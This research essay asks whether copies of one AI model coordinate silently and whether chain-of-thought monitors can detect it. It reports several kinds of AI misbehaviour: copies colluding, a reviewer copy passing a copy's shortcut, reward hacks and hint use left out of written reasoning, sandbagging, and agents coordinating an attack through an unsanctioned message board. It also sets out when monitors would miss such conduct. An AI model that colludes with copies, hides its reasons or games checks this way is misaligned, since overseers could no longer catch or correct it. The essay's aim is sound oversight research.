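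A fairer baseline is how often copies of the same model agree when they have no reason to match. If asking them to match raises the favourite's probability to 0.9, and the other three names share the rest, the copies agree 81% of the time. Shared bias accounts for 52 of those percentage points, and trying to match accounts for the other 29.

*Can LLMs Coordinate?* describes a test without this control, using five reasoning models from different companies rather than copies. Asked to match one another on 75 short prompts, all five answered "7" for a number between 1 and 10 and "pond" for a minor lake. A commenter objected that this looked like shared bias, not mutual reasoning. The experimenter replied by quoting a chain of thought in which Claude considers what other models would pick and looks for a "Schelling point answer". This is evidence that Claude was trying to match the other models,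 but not that trying made a difference. The experimenter agreed that asking for short answers without mentioning the game would be interesting.

A model can score well above the baseline in a matching game by predicting what its copy will say, without reasoning about logical correlation. A player who expects her partner to say "Paris" should say "Paris" too. Causal and evidential decision theorists agree on this, whether the partner is a copy or a stranger with predictable tastes. A prisoner's dilemma does test whether a model acts on the correlation, because a player who cares only about her own points has a reason to cooperate only if she treats her choice as evidence about the other player's.

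### What the control reveals

Ballestero and colleagues' experiment included such a control, which accounts for 58 of the 72 percentage points of agreement they found between copies trying to match. Ten of their 16 models are reasoning models and six are not. Averaging the published rates within each group gives this comparison:

| Agreement between instances of one model | No reason to match | Trying to match | Trying to differ |
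|---|---|---|---|
| Ten reasoning models | 51% | 71% | 17% |
| Six other models | 70% | 76% | 44% |

When trying to match, the reasoning models gained about 20 points over their baseline, while the other models gained only about 5. The other models still did slightly better overall because they started from a much higher baseline. The reasoning models also adjusted more when they had to differ. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing, because the groups differ in other ways. The prompts for matching and differing also told every model to think thoroughly, so even the other models may have written out some reasoning.

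Ballestero and colleagues searched those six models' written reasoning for words to do with standing out, obscurity or randomness, and found none in the text from Gemma 3 27B or GPT-4o. Gemma's instances agreed 92% of the time with no reason to match, 92% when trying to match and 93% when trying to differ, which is what a shared bias alone would produce. GPT-4o's instances agreed 54% of the time with no reason to match, 74% when trying to match and 39% when trying to differ. GPT-4o therefore adjusted to its partner's likely choice, apparently without writing about it, although it may have used words that the search missed.

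Written reasoning can also reduce agreement. When Ballestero and colleagues told 14 of the models to think thoroughly but gave them no reason to match, agreement between instances fell from 57% to 45%. A likely explanation is that longer reasoning gives two samples more chances to diverge. The effect of trying to match is larger when measured against this lower baseline than in the headline figures.

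Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy changed agreement by no more than 2 points, but it changed the written reasoning much more. The models wrote more about options that were natural meeting points, and less about what would stand out to the other player. Here the written reasoning about copies seems to have had little effect on the choices.

An earlier test on instances of the same model also found that writing out reasoning did not reliably help them coordinate. *Research update*, an undated post on "cross-instance coordination", reports that written reasoning began to help Llama models coordinate, rather than hinder them, at about 70 billion parameters. Their results with written reasoning exceeded the control only at about 405 billion. Without a chain of thought, GPT-4o scored slightly above the control, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Some models,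 especially DeepSeek V3, wrote out reasoning even in the condition meant to exclude it, so experimenters have to check the outputs for stray reasoning.

### Does more reasoning help?

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions from an older experiment with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models picked an option freely, guessed another player's choice or tried to match it. The score is the chance that two answers match, multiplied by the number of options, so with five options random choice scores 1 and perfect agreement scores 5.

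In one question, participants chose among winning champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing. People scored 1.46 when picking freely and 4.33 when trying to match, because they converged on money. The models scored 2.80 when picking freely and 2.71 when trying to match, so trying to match didn't raise their score. These scores pool answers from several different models, so they mostly reflect agreement between different models rather than between copies of one model.

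Aharon and colleagues also varied how much one model, GPT-oss-120B, reasoned. In this test the players were copies, although the prompt described the partner only as another LLM. More reasoning didn't reliably improve coordination and sometimes made it worse. The model often wrote an elaborate rationale and then chose the first option on the list, which doesn't help when the players see the options in different orders. More reasoning can also turn up more options that seem to stand out. On a question about years, with a prompt that stressed local culture, the model often chose 1978, when Nottingham Forest won the football league, over the obvious 2000. However, even the lowest setting lets this model write some reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show how well it coordinates without any.

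Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, did include a condition with direct answers. They gave two players a profession each and asked them to choose the same word from a list of four. Each of the 14 models played 90 games, 1,260 in all, which implies that both players in a game ran on the same model. For a chef and a surgeon, the words might be "oven", "scalpel", "knife" and "house". The best choice depends on what each player knows:

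- If both know the other's profession, they should choose the word related to both, "knife".
- If only the chef knows, the chef should choose "scalpel", because the surgeon has no reason to think of cooking. The surgeon should expect this and choose "scalpel" too.
- If neither knows, they should choose the common word that is related to neither profession, "house".

The second case resembles the server example where only one instance can see that the other job runs on its own model. Most models settled on the right word only 20% to 30% of the time. Two players choosing at random would both pick it about 6% of the time and match on any word 25% of the time. Written reasoning tended to reduce matches on the wrong words and sometimes increased matches on the right one, but only the most capable models used it to coordinate successfully.

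Gemini 3.1 Pro was right nearly every time in the first two cases, even when told to answer directly. This isn't clear evidence of silent inference, because the model may have reasoned out of sight before answering. It is a reasoning model, and Rocca and colleagues ran it with default settings. When neither player knew the other's profession, even this model struggled unless the prompt told it to consider what its partner knew.

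Copies in different roles can do badly even when they write. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob, behind a wall, has to name it. Both gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points, or she can give up 5 points to remove the wall. They earn 10 if they share a code, such as "light on means cat". Without a shared code, guessing earns 0 on average, while removing the wall guarantees a net 5 points.

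As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time, but only about 5% of the time when the prompt said that Bob was an identical instance of the same model. When it left the wall in place, it turned the light on no matter which animal it saw, so Bob learned nothing from the light. It behaved as though copies must share a code, but it had no consistent code. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean "cat", so its instances could coordinate. To benefit from being alike, copies need to know which of their habits are consistent.

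More reasoning had mixed effects in this game too. It led Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to remove the wall more often, but it made Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 mini worse because they more often imagined a convention that didn't exist. Hayler and colleagues also had models write programs that played both roles. When they combined Alice's part from one program with Bob's part from another, the pair scored significantly worse than either program did alone, because the same model had written incompatible plans from the same prompt.

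### Dilemmas answered at once

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash in social dilemmas, both with medium reasoning and with an instruction to return only its decision. In one-shot games, both versions defected almost every time, as did the other recent models. Models also played against copies of themselves, so copies of Gemini almost always made the same choice without writing out any reasoning, but they did worse than if both had cooperated.

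Kundu and colleagues found that the same model, also without written reasoning, cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs when it was told the other player was very similar. A fixed shared bias can't explain the difference between the two results, but a learned rule could, as Gemini's response to meaningless similarity scores suggests.

Gemini also did about as well without reasoning in a more complicated setting, where Tewolde and colleagues had the same players meet repeatedly. On a scale where 0 is the payoff from everyone defecting and 1 is the payoff from everyone cooperating, it averaged 0.65 without reasoning and 0.63 with it. Responding sensibly to a partner's past moves evidently doesn't require written reasoning, though this kind of cooperation depends on repeated play rather than on similarity.

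Non-reasoning models defect as consistently as reasoning models. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that this is because developers train all modern models on reasoning that other models wrote. If so, non-reasoning models may have in their weights a learned rule that defection is the better choice, which other models had first derived in writing. A rule for cooperating with copies could spread in the same way.

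### How plausible is each route?

Shared bias is certainly real, since every controlled experiment with copies finds some. But it is the most limited route to coordination, because it only makes copies agree on what each would have done anyway and can't direct them towards a new goal.

A learned rule is plausible for simple and common situations. Kimi's training showed that rewards in games between copies can change how a model treats a copy, but Kimi moved towards defection and still wrote out an argument. To learn a rule for cooperating, a model would need either training that rewards it or enough text that recommends it.

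Carried-over reasoning needs a channel, such as a notes file, but the model that receives the conclusion has to do little. Hayler and colleagues came close to demonstrating this when they tried to improve coordination by adding a short principle to the agents' prompts, telling them not to rely on arbitrary conventions. With the principle, agents consistently removed the wall in the cat-and-dog game. Failures became less common in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five of nine for GPT-5.2.

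Hayler and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 develop a principle automatically, using trial runs in which Grok wrote programs for two of the games. The resulting sentence also helped Grok when it played directly. This shows that one model can benefit from a conclusion another model reached. However, the Grok instances still wrote out their own reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show that they would act on the conclusion without writing any reasoning.

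Whether a model makes the inference silently depends most on the task. In a familiar dilemma with two options, where the prompt gives the payoffs and identifies the other player as a copy, the model only has to estimate how likely the copy is to make the same choice, multiply the payoffs by that probability and compare the options. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect scores on ten-step lookups and false-belief questions, without any writing, suggest that it can easily do this. The inference is less likely in ordinary work, where the model would first have to notice that another agent is a copy and that this matters.

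A novel plan with many parts is much harder to coordinate on. Suppose two copies that can't communicate must each choose which of them will act, on which file, at what time and in what order, and each question has several reasonable answers. If they had six such choices and matched on each 72% of the time, independently, they would match on all six only 14% of the time. The 72% comes from simple questions that the models could think about in writing. The choices would also depend on one another, which uses up the network's depth, and the copies would need a rule for dividing the roles.

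Copies of GPT-5.2 failed to agree on the meaning of a single light even with written reasoning, so current models are unlikely to agree on an elaborate plan without writing anything. They could do better if each part of the plan had an obvious default, or if they settled one part at a time and could observe each other's actions.

### An experiment that would separate the routes

Researchers could test these explanations with dilemmas that a model has to answer in a single token. Each would describe an unfamiliar situation and offer two options, with arbitrary labels that the researchers swap at random. They would check that the model produced no hidden reasoning, and start each trial without notes or memory so that it couldn't draw on earlier reasoning. With open-weight models, they could read the probability of each answer directly. Otherwise they would need nearly 400 answers per condition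 to tell a cooperation rate of 50% from one of 60%.

A player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player B points. According to the prompt, copies with matching prompts in earlier games followed each other's lead 70% of the time and otherwise defected. Cooperation is then worthwhile for an evidential reasoner if 0.7 × B is greater than 1, which is true when B is 2 but not when B is 1.1.

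The researchers would independently vary whether the other player has the same weights, whether its prompt matches, and the size of B. If they start from a case in which the model cooperates with a copy, each route predicts a different pattern.

| Source of the choice | The other player is now a different model | The copy no longer knows whom it faces | B falls from 2 to 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent inference | Defects | Defects | Defects |
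| Learned rule about copies | Defects | Still cooperates | Still cooperates |
| Shared bias | Still cooperates | Still cooperates | Same response as with any other player |

Another condition would pair the model with a different company's model that had also followed its lead 70% of the time. The model should cooperate if it is silently reasoning from the correlation, which is just as strong here, and defect if it is applying a rule about copies. To test for carried-over reasoning, the researchers could add a note from an earlier instance, then replace it with one that recommends the opposite.

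A model might have learned a more detailed rule that takes payoffs into account. The researchers could therefore try many unusual values for B and for the chance of following, and check whether the model switches at the points given by the calculation. A rule that gets all of these right would amount to doing the calculation. The test also needs a model that cooperates with copies when it is allowed to write, because a model that reasons causally would defect throughout, and its answers would look the same as those of a model with a simple bias towards defection.

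The same method could show the limit of coordination without written reasoning. Researchers could ask two copies to make two, four or six linked choices, with and without written reasoning, and compare the results with a control in which the copies have no reason to match. If only the copies that write still match on the longer plans, the number of choices at which the others start to fail would be an estimate of that limit.

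## If a model does write about its copies, can the text be believed?

Suppose a model writes "the other instance will probably choose as I do" and then leaves half the processors free. It may have used that sentence to reach its decision, the way a person uses carried digits when multiplying on paper. Or it may have already settled on sharing and then written a reason that fits. The transcript is the same in both cases, but the choice depends on the writing only in the first.

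A chain of thought is faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", a definition that *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues) takes from earlier work. Nobody has a separate record of that process to compare with the text, so researchers change the text or the prompt and see whether the answer changes.

### Cutting, corrupting and replacing the text

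In 2023, Lanham and colleagues ran several such tests on a model with 175 billion parameters, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question they collected 100 chains of thought, most of them three to six sentences long.

"Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" reports a test in which a model had to answer with none of its chain of thought, then with only the first sentence, then the first two, and so on. If the model gives the same answer without the reasoning, the reasoning probably didn't produce it. The chain of thought changed the answer less than 10% of the time on the three easiest question sets and more than 60% of the time on algebra problems.

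The researchers also inserted errors into the model's working. In one problem, 30% of an invented population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so 7.2% of the population have at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% and let the model continue from there, it calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. The model was evidently using the written working. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have either noticed and corrected the error or ignored the text.

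The last two columns of the table show how often each change led to a different answer, averaged over the places where the researchers made that change.

| Questions | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | Answer differs after a cut | Answer differs after an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
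| Easy school science (ARC) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

On the logic questions, written reasoning hardly improved the model's accuracy but often changed its answer. Similarly, in a dilemma between copies, a model may not need to write in order to choose but might still choose differently if it does.

Larger models relied less on the reasoning they wrote. On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters more often changed its answer after reasoning than the one with 175 billion did. On addition problems, reliance also fell as the problems got easier. A two-option dilemma with a copy is easy for current models, so these results give some reason to expect the text to matter little there.

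Two more tests checked for hidden computation. In one, replacing the chain of thought with rows of dots gave no gain over answering at once, so the 2023 model wasn't using the extra tokens for hidden work. That finding no longer applies to all models, since Claude Opus 4.5 does better on mathematics when it gets meaningless filler. In the other test, a second model that hadn't seen the question reworded the reasoning. Accuracy stayed about the same, which suggests that the original wording didn't contain a private code.

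Lanham and colleagues warn that reasoning can influence an answer without being faithful, and can be faithful even if it comes after the decision. A model might decide immediately and then accurately report why. These tests show whether the text affects the answer, but not whether it gives the model's real reasons.

### Planting a hint

In another kind of experiment, researchers give the model a reason to change its answer, so they know what to look for in its chain of thought. They ask a question once without a hint and once with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, although some switches happen by chance. The researchers then check whether the chain of thought gives the hint as a reason.

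Lanham and colleagues describe an early version of this experiment, which Turpin and colleagues ran in 2023. They put worked examples in the prompt that biased the model towards a particular answer. For instance, the right option might be the first one in every example. The model's answers followed the bias, but its chains of thought gave other explanations and didn't mention the examples.

Models trained to reason at length still leave things out. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a 2025 Anthropic study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often failed to mention hints that had driven their answers. They mentioned some types of hint only 25% of the time.

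Newer studies separate the chain of thought from the answer that the user sees, and the difference can be very large. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports these figures for three models:

| Model | Acknowledges the hint in its chain of thought | Acknowledges the hint in its answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

For these models, a monitor who can read the chain of thought would see nearly every hint acknowledged, while a user who sees only the answer would see almost none acknowledged. Someone who wants to know whether a model took a copy into account should therefore read its chain of thought and not rely on the explanation in its answer.

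The rates also depend on how researchers score the text. *Lie to Me* used two automatic methods across all its models. Claude Sonnet, acting as a judge, rated 69.7% of the chains of thought faithful, while a method that relied partly on matching text patterns rated 82.6% faithful. The gap was widest for sycophancy hints, at 43 percentage points. A model may write that the user seems to favour option C, then argue for C on other grounds. Whether that counts as admitting the influence depends on the definition used. The same problem arises if a model writes "the other vendor is also me" and then argues from fairness.

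Models in every family that *Lie to Me* tested were less faithful about social pressure than about hints that involved breaking rules. Favouring a copy may be more like giving in to social pressure than like using a leaked answer, since it depends on who the other party is. If so, models may be especially likely to leave this favouritism out of their written reasoning, though nobody has tested this.

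### What happened when grading reached the reasoning

Training can widen the gap between what a model does and what it writes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives an example. Google analysed how reward hacks were affected in an existing training run where the grading put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. A reward hack is when a model gets a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task as intended.

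During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the model's solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who tracked only the words would have thought that hacking was declining.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, say from 100 to 126, then the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46, while the mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80. So the model still mentioned most of its hacks, probably more briefly or in blander words.

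This was a small run that wasn't part of any production model, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger runs. But in a similar Google run where the model's thoughts were hidden from the grading process, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the thoughts caused the decline.

A developer can be tempted to apply such pressure because it can improve the model. *CoT Monitoring*, a study by OpenAI, found that rewarding a model for satisfying a monitor that reads its chain of thought can make it more capable and better aligned, if the optimisation is light. Anthropic exposed chains of thought to grading pressure "quite a lot", according to thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

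If a developer penalises its models for writing about going easy on their copies, they might write about it less but keep doing it, judging by Google's run. By contrast, when training graded only Kimi's choices, its written argument changed along with its behaviour.

Some models can also control their reasoning text on request. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro can do this better than any current model, and that nobody knew when it came out because the benchmark for it didn't exist yet. If a model can leave something out when asked, there is one less reason to think it couldn't do so unasked, though this doesn't show that it does.

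### Two ways to misread a trace about copies

A reader of a model's chain of thought about its copies can wrongly believe a superrational argument when the model generally cooperates and would have shared with anyone. Conversely, the reader can wrongly believe an argument from fairness when the model shares only because the other party is a copy.

Models do have general habits of this kind. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which three earlier models were at least as cooperative in the prisoner's dilemma as a typical person. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were also unusually forgiving. Most recent models defect in one-shot games when told to maximise their own points, but prompts for ordinary work seldom tell them to do that. A model with a cooperative habit could easily write a superrational argument when it sees the words "same weights", because its training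 data contains many such arguments. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, mentioning a copy changed models' writing far more than their choices.

There is less evidence for the opposite mistake, but what models are told about the other player can affect what they do. Kundu and colleagues cite an experiment by Long and Teplica on repeated public goods games. Models contributed different amounts when told that they were playing with their own named model than when told only that the other player was an AI agent.

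Changing only one phrase in the prompt tests for both mistakes. In the server example, researchers would run the prompt many times with the words "the other job runs on a model with the same weights as yours" and many times with "the other job runs on a different model", then compare how often the model leaves half the processors free.

| Reason the model writes when facing a copy | It also leaves room for a different model | It takes everything from a different model |
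|---|---|---|
| "We will both decide the same way" | A general habit is enough to explain the choice | The choice depends on facing a copy, as the text suggests |
| "Sharing is fair" | The choice is consistent with the text | The choice depends on facing a copy, and the text leaves this out |

Researchers already test other motives like this. *Why do models task game* found that DeepSeek V4 Pro's beliefs about oversight and about its grader's ability causally influence whether it cheats on a task. Anthropic takes a similar approach when investigating models that covertly sabotaged AI research, treating their chains of thought cautiously and also comparing their behaviour across similar runs. One reason to do this is that a model that fails to see a harm needs different safeguards from one that sees it and goes ahead. Likewise, a disposition to favour copies might need correction even though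 a general habit of sharing may not.

The phrase "a different model" also changes both whether the other party has the same weights and how likely it is to make the same decisions. Za and colleagues' results suggest that the second matters more. A third version of the prompt should therefore describe a different model that nearly always makes the same decisions. If the model being tested leaves room only when the other party has the same weights, a superrational argument in its chain of thought is misleading.

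A model can also have both reasons at once. If it would leave room for a stranger out of habit, it didn't need the copy argument to leave room for a copy, though that argument might have been enough by itself. Researchers could test this by increasing the number of points the model loses by leaving room. Suppose that leaving room gives the other job 2 points, and that a copy follows the model's lead 95% of the time and otherwise defects. An evidential reasoner would then leave room for a copy as long as it lost fewer than 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 points by doing so. If the model stops leaving room for strangers when it would lose 1.5 points, but still does so for copies, habit is no longer enough and the presence of a copy is making the difference.

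These comparisons describe how a model tends to behave, so they can't establish what happened in a single transcript. If a model shares with strangers 60% of the time and with copies 90% of the time, it sometimes shares because the other party is a copy, but the rates don't show which times.

### Cutting a trace that changes direction

Researchers can use the cutting test again to find out whether the writing mattered in a particular case. The test is most informative when a model switches conclusions partway through, as Kimi did at the fair when it argued first for slashing its price and then for holding it. Researchers would stop the text at several points, make Kimi answer immediately, and repeat this enough times to estimate how often it holds its price at each point.

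If Kimi almost always answers "hold" before it has written any reasoning, and still does so after writing the argument for slashing, it probably settled on holding from the start. The argument for slashing would then only make it look as if Kimi had considered both sides. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* mentions a study that found this kind of "reasoning theater" by reading models' activations, in which the models settled on an answer early but kept writing as though they were still working it out.

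If Kimi instead answers "slash" until it writes that two identical vendors can only both hold or both slash, and answers "hold" from then on, that passage changed the choice. The result could also be mixed, with Kimi starting at "hold", switching to "slash" after the argument for slashing, and then switching back. The text would be influencing Kimi throughout, even though Kimi's first and last answers were the same.

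Cutting the reasoning short can mislead, because a model that has written three sentences in favour of slashing may answer "slash" to be consistent with them, even if it would have reached a different answer by continuing. Researchers could therefore also delete the passage where Kimi changes direction and let it carry on writing. If it nearly always returns to the same argument, that passage wasn't essential, even if Kimi did need to write the argument somewhere.

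They could also corrupt the passage, for example by changing "the same weights" to "different weights" in Kimi's own text while leaving the prompt alone. But Kimi repeats its argument several times and could recover the correct fact from the prompt or a later repetition. So a single error may have no effect even if the argument as a whole determines Kimi's choice.

### Does a monitor need the whole truth?

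Defenders of chain-of-thought monitoring can accept most of this, because a monitor only needs the dangerous part of the reasoning to be visible, not a complete and accurate account of why a model did something. If a model writes "I'll make the tests pass by deleting them", the monitor can stop it, even if the rest of the text is padding. *CoT Monitoring* found that GPT-4o could read the reasoning of a more capable model, o3-mini, and catch it cheating on coding tasks.

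The case for believing the text is strongest when the model can't do the dangerous thing without writing out its reasoning. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of recent research, calls results on monitoring very promising if chains of thought remain necessary for the computation. It also says monitoring could fail if models learn to do complex reasoning internally, or if they present harmful reasoning as legitimate.

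A model's reasoning about its copies can be very short. In one of Kundu and colleagues' examples, Qwen considers another player that is 40% similar to it. It multiplies 0.4 by the 2 points for mutual cooperation to get 0.8, compares this with the 1 point it expects from defecting, and defects. A calculation this short doesn't need to be written down. Gemini made much the same choices in this game when it wrote no reasoning.

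Suppose a coding agent has taken a shortcut, and the agent checking its work runs on the same model. The checker might reason, "It would pass my work, so I'll pass this." This dangerous step is one short sentence, and a capable model doesn't need to write it down. So the safety of the arrangement depends on whether the model writes it down anyway.

The hint experiments are a rough guide to how often that might be, because a model doesn't need to write down that it is following a hint either. Their results range from 25% to nearly 98%, depending on the model, the hint and the scoring. Even the lowest figure could help a developer who reads many transcripts. If a model mentions the real reason in a quarter of the cases where it acts on it, and the cases are independent, the chance of at least one mention in ten cases is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. The developer would probably discover the disposition,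 but most of the individual decisions would already have taken effect. If training has taught the model never to mention the real reason, reading more transcripts won't help.

The monitor also has to recognise the sentence as dangerous. "The other instance will probably leave room too" sounds like ordinary consideration, and it may be. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when a model's reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong. Coordination between copies may often be such a case, because leaving half the processors free or approving a colleague's code is normal behaviour, and only the reason for it would be concerning.

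## What could a monitor that reads the reasoning catch?

Copies that coordinate may do nothing that looks unusual, so a monitor has to look for their reasons in the chain of thought. A simple search for mentions of copies would return mostly harmless text, because agents that work in teams have ordinary reasons to write about each other. An agent may note that another instance is already editing a file, or plan to split a job among three instances of itself, without using its own choice to predict what another instance will choose.

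### What to look for

When an agent writes out its copy reasoning in full, a monitor can recognise three steps. The agent identifies another agent as the same model, predicts that agent's choice from its own, and treats the prediction as a reason to act. This reasoning may still be harmless, as on the shared server, so the monitor also has to judge whether the action goes against what the user or developer wanted. A coding agent's action clearly does if it skips a required test because "the reviewer is the same model and will let it through".

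The monitor can recognise more if it knows which agents run on the same model. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent doesn't need to write down what its monitor already knows. If the agent skips the step 2 × 2 = 4 in a long multiplication, a monitor that knows what 2 × 2 is can still follow the working. Similarly, a monitor can learn more from "the other job will leave room too" if it knows the other job belongs to a copy.

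Copies that exchange messages leave much more to read. In June and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's premises to find out what happened. According to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, about 700 agents joined the attack, and 95% of them were copies running on the same internal model. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files to examine. Copies that rely on copy reasoning send no messages, so their chains of thought may be the only place where their plan appears in words.

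Even in exercises like these, a model's talk of other agents is weak evidence that it will try to contact them. OpenAI found that 43% of a sample of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts at very similar problems contained some speculation about other agents and the chance of contacting them. The figure for Astra was under 4%, and it arguably tried to make contact in 0.2% of cases. So roughly 19 out of 20 Astra transcripts that raised the possibility contained no attempt at contact.

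### A thousand false alarms

Suppose a monitor reads a million transcripts, of which 10 contain harmful copy coordination, and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, or about 1,000. Suppose also that the agents write down their real reason in a quarter of the harmful cases, the lowest rate in the hint experiments, and that the monitor recognises it every time. It then correctly flags two or three transcripts. About 1 in 400 flagged transcripts would contain harmful coordination.

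If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, checking 1,000 takes about 167 hours, or a month's work for one person. A large developer can staff that for a million transcripts, but the hours grow with the number of transcripts. A monitor that flagged every mention of another instance would be useless, because if 40% of ordinary transcripts contained such a mention, it would raise 400,000 false alarms per million.

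A second monitor could reread the flagged transcripts. If it cleared 99% of the false alarms, only 10 would remain. But that assumes the two monitors make unrelated mistakes, and innocent text that looks suspicious to one language model may well look suspicious to another.

In OpenAI's simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, the company's monitor gave 34 of Astra's attempts a severity of 3 or higher, on a scale from 0 to 4. At that rate, a million tasks would produce about 630 such flags. The monitor flagged another 13.6% of tasks at severity 1 or 2, or about 136,000 per million.

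OpenAI reserves severity 4 for behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan, which would presumably include harmful coordination between copies. It reports that the monitor has only ever assigned this level by mistake or in artificial tests. Such tests can show whether the monitor recognises the examples its designers thought of, but not how many real cases it would miss.

### Five hundred chances to notice

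Large numbers of copies cause extra work for a monitor, but they also give it more chances. Suppose N copies face the same situation and all reason about each other. Each writes the reasoning down with probability v, and the monitor notices written reasoning with probability r. The monitor catches any given copy with probability vr and misses it with probability 1 − vr. If the copies are independent, it misses all of them with probability (1 − vr)^N, so its chance of catching at least one is

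1 − (1 − vr)^N.

If each copy writes the reasoning down 2% of the time and the monitor notices it half the time, the chance of catching any given copy, vr, is 1%. With 500 copies, the monitor has a 99.3% chance of catching at least one, and about 300 copies are enough for a 95% chance. One catch is also unusually informative about the other copies, because they have the same weights and probably the same disposition.

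This is reasoning, not measurement. Nobody has measured v or r for copy reasoning, and the figures above are only examples.

More copies also produce more false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a monitor has a 39% chance of flagging at least one of 500 innocent copies. The developer can allow for this by counting flags. Innocent copies would produce three or more flags only about 1.4% of the time, while coordinating copies would do so about 91% of the time. Grouping transcripts by model and situation therefore gives better evidence than judging each one alone.

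A monitor is much less likely to catch a copy when only a few are involved. With vr at 1%, a monitor watching one coding agent and one reviewer has only a 2% chance of catching either one. It would need to see the same arrangement many times, and by then the reviewer might already have approved a lot of bad code.

### When every copy is silent

The formula depends most on the assumption that the copies are independent. Copies with identical prompts draw their tokens independently, but from the same probabilities. If the copies never write this reasoning down, v is 0 for all of them, and reading 500 transcripts reveals no more than reading one.

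An average rate can hide differences between situations. Suppose a model writes down its copy reasoning 2% of the time, averaged over many kinds of situation. If the rate is 2% in every kind, 500 copies would very likely reveal the reasoning to the monitor. But if the rate is 20% in a tenth of the kinds and zero in the rest, the monitor would almost certainly catch the copies in that tenth and have no chance of catching them in the other nine tenths, however many copies there were.

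The rates from the hint experiments don't show which pattern is more realistic, because they are averages too. A model that mentions a hint 25% of the time could be mentioning it at random, or always mentioning it on a quarter of the questions and never on the rest. Researchers could distinguish these cases by asking each question many times. Guan and colleagues already sample 30 answers to each version of a problem in some of their evaluations. A model with a 25% chance of mentioning the hint in each answer would omit it from all 30 only about 0.02% of the time, so 30 omissions would suggest that the model consistently leaves the hint out on that question.

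The monitor can also make the same mistake on every copy. If it misreads a phrase as harmless and all 500 copies use that phrase, it may miss all of them.

### What OpenAI's evaluations measure

Researchers have measured what monitors catch for behaviour other than copy reasoning. In the evaluations OpenAI published in December 2025, one model performs a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. The researchers check the monitor's answer against the truth, and they vary whether the monitor sees only the chain of thought, only the actions and outputs, or both.

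The main score, g-mean², in its basic form multiplies the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of harmless cases it leaves alone. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, because it leaves no harmless case alone.

There are three kinds of evaluation. The first tests whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took to reach a solution. The second tests whether it can identify a property of the model's output, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task. The third is closest to copy reasoning. As in the hint experiments, the researchers change one thing in the model's situation, but here they test whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer. That change could be a sentence identifying the other agent as a copy.

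Guan and colleagues measure such an influence as the rate of a behaviour with the change minus the rate without it. If a model leaves room for a different model 60% of the time and for a copy 90% of the time, the effect is 30 percentage points, a third of the 90%. A monitor that always attributed the behaviour to the other model being a copy would be wrong in about two thirds of the cases where the model leaves room for a copy.

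Small effects are easy to confuse with chance. In one of OpenAI's training runs, monitorability seemed to fall on a test of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). Guan and colleagues found that the score was increasingly based on problems where the model only appeared to sandbag because of random variation. The same could happen in a test of copy reasoning if the presence of a copy made little difference to the model's choices.

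Across models, monitors generally do better when the chain of thought is longer. They may therefore have trouble catching a model's reasoning about its copies, because the argument for cooperating with a copy can be very short.

### How well models control what they write

It is more plausible that copies would all leave the same thing out of their chains of thought if models can decide what to omit. OpenAI tests a related ability, which it calls CoT controllability, by giving a model an ordinary problem and an instruction about how to write its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. The score is the share of chains of thought that comply. Because the instructions are harmless, the score is only indirect evidence of whether a model could hide misbehaviour.

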